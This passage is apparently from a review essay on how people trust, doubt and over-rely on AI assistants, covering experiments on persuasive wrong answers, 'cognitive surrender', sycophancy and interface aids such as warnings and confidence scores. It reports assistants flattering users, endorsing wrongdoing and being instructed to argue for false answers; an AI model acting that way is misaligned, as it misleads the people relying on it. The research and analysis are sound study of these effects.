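A good part of the assistant's influence came from its arguments. In the third experiment, half of the students saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. On the last question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Students who received feedback were more likely to follow the last hint if the earlier hints had been right (25%) than if they had been wrong (6%). Without feedback, the accuracy of the earlier hints again made little difference (19% against 16%). People therefore seem to learn about a talking assistant much as they learn about any other signal, by counting how often it is right.

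An assistant that flattered the student in its first message also had about two and a half times the odds of persuading the student, even after Jones and colleagues controlled for how the student had opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference.

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. From the first conversation, participants who disagreed with their adviser adopted its answer far more often if the adviser was GPT-5 (83%) than if it was a person (50%). The adviser's past accuracy also mattered much more for GPT-5. On the last question, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference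 that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, so the results don't show that people trust AI more than a knowledgeable friend. About half the time, the advisers had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said, for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such errors make people less likely to believe an adviser who is right.

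Participants seemed better at judging people than the AI. They adopted a human adviser's last answer 65% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. This gives a d′ of about 0.8 for human advisers and 0.4 for the AI, though the gap is not statistically significant. Human advisers were least convincing, at 26%, when they defended a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. This fits Sperber and Mercier's view that human vigilance developed for dealing with other people. People tend to argue badly for things they don't believe, and GPT-5 had much less difficulty, if any, in doing so.

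### Accuracy follows the AI, but confidence does not

An assistant can mislead people without being instructed to win an argument. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

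In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave summarise as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15. Participants with access opened the chat about half the time. If access made no difference when they left the chat closed, the effect on the puzzles where they opened it was about twice as large, a gain of roughly 46 points or a loss of roughly 27.

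Participants who consulted the AI followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

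The 80% figure is too high as a measure of surrender. The AI gave the tempting wrong answers, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed the AI would have given the same answer anyway. Others may have thought hard and found its explanation convincing. Shaw and Nave didn't observe how much people thought before answering. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of the AI's influence than the share of people who agreed with it.

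The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, this time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, participants who consulted the AI at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, which is higher than the accuracy without AI or time pressure. When the AI was wrong, they solved only 12%.

Participants' confidence followed accuracy much less closely. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Part of that increase was justified, because the AI's right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt, and overall accuracy rose by about 5 points. But participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when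 it had been right.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article by the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them using AI. The AI users overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

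### The disappearance of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people decline to answer when they can't tell whether an answer is right. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could consult StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

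In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with AI available. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI gave more answers than people without it but got fewer of the questions right (9.2% compared with 27.5%), so some must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed. One of the experiments measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

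Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for responding when they have a fluent answer in front of them. Given the confidence ratings, people may instead have kept the same threshold and felt surer because they had an answer from a source they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Advice to be stricter would suit people who had lowered their threshold, whereas people who felt surer would need a reason to doubt the source.

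Participants who accepted the AI's answers may have made the best decision they could with the information available. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, these models got most of them right, so someone used to such models had good reason to expect a right answer. They also argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The experiments are stronger evidence that people couldn't tell from the answers that this model was much worse than the ones they were used to.

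### What money and feedback restored

If people accept wrong answers because little depends on them, paying for accuracy should help. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". In the first, payment did not significantly change how often people answered "I don't know". In the second, which reminded participants of the payment before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, still far below the 41% among people with the same payments but no AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share rose from 1% to 7%.

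These participants answered so often that they would have done better to decline every question and lose nothing. With payments and reminders but no AI, people got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, so the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions. With AI, people got 16% right and about 76% wrong, for a loss of about 36 cents.

Money had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. They consulted it less often. In the experiment with reminders, they did so 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of right answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points across the three experiments. They also became a little more willing to rely on their own guess, which was usually more likely to be right than the AI's answer.

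Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback and found a much larger change. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved, and learned after every attempt whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, up from 87.6%. Their discernment therefore improved, with d′ rising from about 0.3 to 1.2.

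The most likely reason is that they worked out more of the puzzles themselves. The same bonuses and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle where no AI was available. Anyone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that an AI's answer of 10 cents is wrong. Money may have done less for the film questions because someone who hasn't seen the film can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle, however hard they try. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this explanation, since participants could find the error by looking and higher pay again reduced over-reliance.

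Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed. The other two teams tested them separately. Feedback alone reduced the share of unsure students who followed a consistently wrong assistant from 89% to 61%. When people with AI were offered money but no feedback, they remained almost as unwilling to say "I don't know" as before. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but feedback seems to have the stronger effect, at least when people can't work out the answer.

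Even with both bonuses and feedback, participants followed the AI on 58% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong. Among all participants with bonuses and feedback, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 45.5%, far below the 64% they achieved without AI.

### Who resisted best

Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and used a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They looked at puzzles on which people had consulted the AI and it was wrong. The odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than correcting it were 63% lower with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, and 54% lower with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. With each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the odds were more than four times as high.

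Not all of these figures measure skill at doubting. People with high fluid intelligence are better at this sort of puzzle, so they more often had the right answer to compare with the AI's. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, and people may have reported more trust because they had just followed the AI. People who trusted the AI less also showed a smaller difference in accuracy between puzzles where it was right and puzzles where it was wrong. They lost less when it was wrong, but they may also have gained less when it was right.

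Need for cognition also helped slightly in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where each additional standard deviation made students about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Very few of them were advanced in these subjects, so real experts might do better. For everyone else, willingness to think through the argument seems to protect more than having taken a course in the subject.

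### How far the results apply to current chatbots

The assistants in these experiments were wrong on half of the questions or on nearly all of them, far more often than the best current chatbots. The experiments therefore make following the AI look much more harmful than it usually is. Shaw and Nave write that surrendering to the AI is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system does better on average.

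Their own figures support this. People solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the AI was right, 31.5% when it was wrong and 45.8% without it. At these rates, access to the AI raises accuracy as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, but they would solve 95% by copying every answer. Their main problem would then be using the AI too little.

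However, the low error rates of current models don't make errors easier to notice. Participants in these experiments had very good conditions for learning that an assistant was bad, because it failed constantly and some groups were told about each failure immediately, whereas users of a good chatbot rarely see it fail.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the students most like users of a good chatbot are therefore those whose feedback had shown the assistant to be right every time before it argued for something false. Two thirds of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

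That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the assistant was instructed to persuade. Even so, the models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations, and a chatbot without that instruction would presumably back down more often when a user objects. The one-line hints give a rough lower figure. After a perfect record with feedback, a hint that merely stated the wrong answer changed the minds of 25% of students who had been confident and correct. Real chatbots give reasons for their answers but usually aren't instructed to defend a mistake, so their influence probably lies between the two figures.

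The experiments were also short, with at most seven questions in one sitting, whereas many people use the same chatbot for months. Longer use gives people more chances to catch an error, but also longer runs of right answers, which can make them less careful.

The experiments differed most from everyday life in that participants were not supposed to look anything up. Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to consulting other sources, Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone had. The results therefore show how well people judge an AI from its answers, their own knowledge and whatever feedback they receive. None of these experiments measured how often people who doubt a chatbot's answer would check it elsewhere, as they can at home.

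## Experiments on uneven doubt

People using a chatbot at home can look further when they doubt an answer, but they tend to do so mainly when they dislike it. Psychologists call this motivated scepticism. Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated it in 1992 with a fake medical test, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put a drop of saliva on a test strip that would supposedly show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who were hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

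In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of unflattering information, one at a time, until they reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

In both experiments, people needed more evidence for a conclusion they disliked. An essay on Read the Sequences points out that many experiments give people the evidence, whereas in real life they have to put effort into gathering it and decide when they have enough. A chatbot user makes that decision after every reply. Someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless can stop if the answer is yes, but rephrase the question or search the web if it is no.

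Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a similar pattern with political arguments. They asked students for their views on gun control and affirmative action, then had them rate arguments on both sides and told them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They thought up objections to opposing arguments but offered little criticism of those they agreed with. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they preferred sources on their own side. Their views tended to become more extreme, especially among those who knew a lot about politics, who apparently used their knowledge mostly to find objections to the other side's arguments.

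### Chatbots that contradict the user

People also trust an AI less when it contradicts them. Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, ran four experiments with 859 teachers, coaches and students of physical education. Participants judged a scenario, then saw an AI recommendation that agreed or conflicted with their judgement. In the first experiment, conflict lowered trust in the AI by about one standard deviation, a large effect. In the fourth, the drop was less than a quarter as large when the AI gave a reason for its recommendation. Yang did not establish which recommendations were right, and accepts that the lower trust may reflect sound caution, resistance to disagreement, or both.

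*What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews experiments in which advice close to people's first estimate raised their confidence even when it barely changed the estimate, and reports comparable effects for AI advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. For example, a student whose essay already argues for the same conclusion as a chatbot could easily copy an invented statistic from the chatbot's answer.

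But people don't always resist an AI that contradicts them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that although people often discount advice far from their first judgement, clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments on political news in which chatbot fact-checkers changed people's trust in headlines whether or not the chatbot's political leaning matched theirs. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. They probably cared little whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth, so the assistant's answer may have surprised them without being unwelcome.

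Suspicion of the source can make people argue back. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. In this group, 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who read nothing beforehand. This group also wrote more and argued more.

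If the economists are right, this extra doubt kept people from correcting a mistake. People showed this doubt whether or not the misconception matched their party's position, so they were probably reacting to a source they thought was hostile more than defending their party.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Chatbots often agree with users too much, flattering them or endorsing what they have done, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

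Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose actions it endorsed became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Across this experiment and a similar one with invented conflicts, participants trusted the endorsing AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "honest".

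A third experiment measured trust and influence separately. All participants read AI-written replies, but some believed a person had written them. Those who knew the replies came from an AI trusted them less, yet the replies swayed them just as much.

These experiments had no neutral AI, so they can't show whether endorsement raised trust or disapproval lowered it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini alongside two sycophantic versions and one instructed to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Yet people who talked to these versions trusted the accuracy-first one less than the ordinary one, and found it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four.

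Participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Disagreement therefore seems to lower trust more than extra flattery raises it, but each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a small gain. Participants were also discussing contested policies or improving their own emails, so they had little chance to see which version was more accurate.

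Most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) chose the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better. But in about 1.3% of the discussions that *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed, users reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust, because feedback from ChatGPT meant nothing if it would validate any position.

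These users have a point, because a model's agreement is informative only if it would have disagreed with someone who was wrong. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of being in the right in a quarrel. If a model sides 51% of the time with people in the wrong, as in the Reddit test, and 90% of the time with people in the right, its support raises that chance only to 64%.

### After a visible mistake

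Doubt can also be uneven over time. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's on questions such as how well business students would do. People chose the model less often if they had watched it make forecasts and seen it err. This was true even of people who had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

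Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people identical advice on numerical estimates, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), concludes that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally in favour of them. They may avoid useful AI because they can't see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it. Yang adds other factors, including the type of task, earlier experience and information about the system's performance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an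 experiment in which participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

How strongly a user should react to an error depends on the answers that came before it. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 20% on some kind of question. If the first answer the user checks is wrong, there is a 95% chance that the chatbot has the higher error rate. If the user finds the error after checking twenty correct answers, the chance is only about 22%, and the next answer has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Giving up on the chatbot would then be an overreaction, unless the user has an alternative that is wrong less often.

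Dietvorst and colleagues' participants overreacted in this way, but many of Jones and colleagues' students kept following an assistant they knew had been wrong every time.

### Trust from one field to another

The novelist Michael Crichton described another inconsistency. A reader sees that a newspaper article about their own field is full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts the same newspaper on foreign affairs. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

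To test this directly with AI, researchers would show experts a chatbot's mistakes in their own field and then measure how readily they accept its answers in another. The nearest evidence comes from studies with other aims. Jones and colleagues drew their questions from several subjects, so the distrust their students learned from feedback probably carried over from one subject to another. The students without feedback stayed trusting even after resisting wrong arguments. They seem more like Crichton's reader, except that they couldn't be sure the arguments were wrong, while the reader knows the first article was.

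The same pattern can arise without any forgetting. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". A nurse who followed this rule might check many of a chatbot's statements about medication but hardly any about pensions, because mistakes about pensions wouldn't look wrong to her. Another participant had a better rule, and was more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when they were less able to judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed more illogical.

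It can be reasonable to trust a chatbot in one field after finding mistakes in another, because its accuracy varies between subjects and experts probably ask harder questions about their own. But if the nurse knows nothing else about the chatbot's accuracy on pensions, its mistakes about medication should make her somewhat more careful about its pension answers too. She should be more careful still if the likely cause of the mistakes, such as outdated web pages, affects both subjects.

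### When surprise is a good reason to check

Some of this unevenness may be reasonable. An answer that conflicts with good evidence is more likely to be wrong than one that fits it, so it makes sense to check it more closely. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to the user's. The chance that a given answer is wrong then depends on how reliable the user's own belief is.

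| Chance that the user's belief is right | Chance that the chatbot is wrong if it agrees | Chance that the chatbot is wrong if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 55% | 4% | 6% |

A user in the top row should check when the chatbot disagrees and can usually skip the check when it agrees. A user in the bottom row should treat the two cases almost the same.

The right row depends on how often beliefs of this kind turn out to be right, which may be very different from how sure the user feels. On Jones and colleagues' difficult questions, students who felt at least 90% sure were right only 55% of the time. They would have placed themselves in the second row, or even the first, when they belonged in the third. If a 95% accurate chatbot had contradicted them, they would have put the chance that it was wrong at 32% or more, when the actual chance was 6%.

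The same objection applies to the saliva test. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so a result suggesting otherwise is surprising as well as unwelcome. The objection is less convincing for the card experiment, since liking a student is poor evidence that he is intelligent. Druckman and McGrath (2018) similarly argue that Democrats and Republicans may disagree about climate change because they find different sources credible, and not because they reject whatever contradicts their views.

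Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. Either goal can lead people to put in more effort, so you can't tell which goal someone had from how long and carefully they checked.

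How users treat welcome answers is more revealing. A well-founded belief can justify a hard look at an answer that contradicts it, but it doesn't make a weak argument for that belief any stronger. Another warning sign is becoming more certain after the chatbot disagrees. Even the user in the top row, who starts out 99% sure, should then be only 84% sure. Someone who becomes more certain without having found any new evidence is probably just protecting an opinion.

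### Would I have checked the opposite answer?

People can catch much of this uneven doubt by asking themselves whether they would have checked an answer if it had said the opposite. A Michigan voter who would look up an inconveniently early deadline should also look up one that leaves another week, because they could lose their vote if either were wrong. Treating the two answers differently is reasonable only if the voter can name evidence for one of them, such as a letter from the election office.

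Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a very similar question in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They asked people evaluating research on the death penalty to consider whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This made their evaluations less one-sided, but telling people to be fair and unbiased did not.

Users can also actually ask a chatbot the opposite question. One benchmark that Naveed and Fain used describes the same quarrel from each side and records how often a model tells both people they are right. Someone who has fallen out with a flatmate can do the same by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the flatmate would. If the chatbot then sides with the flatmate, its earlier support was no evidence of who was right.

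## Experiments with warnings, sources, confidence scores and pauses

Few people will ask themselves after every reply whether they would have checked the opposite answer. Designers have therefore tried building aids into the chatbot, such as warnings, links to sources, confidence scores and forced pauses. These aids can improve discernment by giving people information that differs between right and wrong answers, or by getting them to use what they already know. A warning that appears under every reply is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can work only in the second way.

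### Warnings

Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw the model's low-confidence words in red or pink, and a third got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the logic questions when their first answer differed from it.

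| Aid | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three groups with an aid followed wrong advice less often, but two of them also followed right advice less often. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and only the warning significantly improved this ratio. Becoming stricter about accepting advice can raise the ratio, but it can't explain why people with the warning also followed right advice slightly more often. The result is still fragile because it was the only significant one among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, and Bo and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

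In the jar task, the same warning seems only to have raised people's threshold for following the advice. Without the warning, people moved more than halfway towards the advice 80% of the time when it was better than their own estimate and 61% of the time when it wasn't. With the warning, the figures were 74% and 53%. Both drops could be due to chance, and d′ stayed at about 0.56.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found clearer benefits from a warning that people read only once. Participants played doctors and sorted tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested a label for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour.

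In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of these ten samples. The error rate was 20% among students who had read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% among those who had read that 20% were wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the difference between the 20% and 13% error rates was not significant. In the second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and is "not infallible" reduced errors on the ten samples from about 30% to 17%. The warnings did not appear to increase errors on samples where the AI was right.

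The task probably explains much of the contrast with Bo and colleagues. People who sorted the samples without AI misjudged only 4% of the kind that the AI got wrong, so anyone prompted by the warning to look again could see the right answer. They also lost nothing by ignoring good advice, because they reached the same answer alone. The experiments therefore couldn't show the usual drawback of a stricter threshold. On the logic questions, people working alone were right only 36% of the time, so those who rejected the advice often had no better answer. The warning may have helped with logic but not with jars because rereading an argument can expose a flaw in it, whereas looking at a jar again doesn't reveal how many beans are hidden in the middle.

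However, the warning did not reliably help even on the easy task. When Vicente and Matute repeated the second experiment with new participants, people with the warning misjudged 32% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 35% for people without it, a difference that was not significant.

In the first experiment, the students who had no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they still made the most errors. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but didn't use this knowledge when they saw a wrong label.

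Blanchard and colleagues find the same weakness across the studies they review. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular falsehoods.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, they helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, these descriptions separate risky answers, such as voting deadlines, from safe ones. Blanchard and colleagues stress that evidence for such targeted information is limited. Someone also has to find the weak spots first and update the descriptions when the model changes.

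### Sources and explanations

A link to a source can give the user evidence about a particular answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. An assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

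When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They did worse than chance because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%, so d′ rose from −0.33 to 0.15. Explanations without links raised agreement with right answers to 78% and with wrong ones to 83%. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right.

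The links helped participants even though they opened them only about a quarter of the time. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one on every question that had them. People were right 60% of the time when they had opened a link and 49% when they hadn't, but those who open links may be more careful anyway. Some participants found an answer more credible because it had sources, even though they didn't read them.

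That shortcut is risky outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, but the pages that Google's AI Overviews cite often don't support every claim in the overview.

Three of Theta's wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was followed by populations of 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil. People agreed less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 70% of those answers.

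Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in an experiment where participants' only task was checking. They asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and acceptance, from which the acceptance rates for right and wrong details can be calculated.

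| Evidence | Right details accepted | Wrong details accepted | d′ | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 25 |

The AI explanation more than doubled the share of errors people accepted, but people's discernment was almost the same in all three groups. The explanation mainly made them more lenient. Irons and colleagues described it as coming from a different AI that would check the answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer, so it was hardly an independent check.

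People were far better at finding errors when they had the text in front of them than in the other experiments. But they had no other task, and Irons and colleagues excluded those who had hardly opened the evidence. The results show how well people can check a detail against a source, but are little evidence of how often they would choose to.

Explanations can do more harm than good when a reader can't judge them. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, had 111 medical students answer exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Study*, Solan's (2026) news report on the trial, students without explanations got 21% of the questions right, those with correct explanations 23% and those with misleading explanations 9%. Solan also reports that both kinds of explanation raised confidence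 about equally, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale.

Students followed misleading explanations far more often than correct ones, which is puzzling. Those who read misleading explanations chose the answer the explanations supported about 64% of the time, while those who read correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. If students simply couldn't tell good explanations from bad, they should have followed both about equally often. Perhaps the misleading explanations, which Teng and colleagues had designed to be plausible, supported one option more directly. The trial is good evidence that false explanations can mislead beginners, but weaker evidence that correct ones can't help them.

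In a similar experiment described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, correct explanations from an AI raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13%, and wrong ones lowered it by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

An explanation could also include the case against the answer, much as Lord and colleagues had people consider the opposite. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong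 ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved discernment, but their own figures don't support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, which gives a discernment score (d′) of 0.57, against 0.54 for the two-sided version. People who saw the two-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers (47%), but with only 25 people per version, that difference could also easily be chance. Two-sided explanations are a sensible idea that needs a larger trial.

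### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. With such scores, even someone who knows nothing about the subject could check the low-scoring answers and accept the rest.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with AI advice. Calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept advice with high scores even when the advice was wrong. When miscalibrated scores were low, people were more likely to reject correct advice. They therefore paid attention to the scores in both cases, and how well they told good advice from bad depended on the quality of the scores.

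People also have trouble noticing when confidence scores are inaccurate. In an experiment from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people shown overconfident scores recognised that they were overconfident. People shown overconfident scores wrongly relied on the AI 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those shown well-calibrated scores.

Good confidence scores may not be enough if people misjudge their own accuracy. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing the AI's confidence did not directly improve performance or make reliance more appropriate. It also found that people relied on the AI inappropriately more often when their own confidence didn't match their accuracy. Someone who feels 90% sure will overrule an AI that is 70% sure, which is a mistake if they are as overconfident as Jones and colleagues' students.

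The coloured words in Bo and colleagues' experiment were another kind of confidence score, and they hardly improved discernment. They marked words that the model had been less likely to choose, which don't always belong to false claims. A word can be unlikely just because there are several ways to phrase a true statement, and a common misconception can be made up entirely of likely words. People who saw the colours also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the same advice without them.

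### Pauses and forced effort

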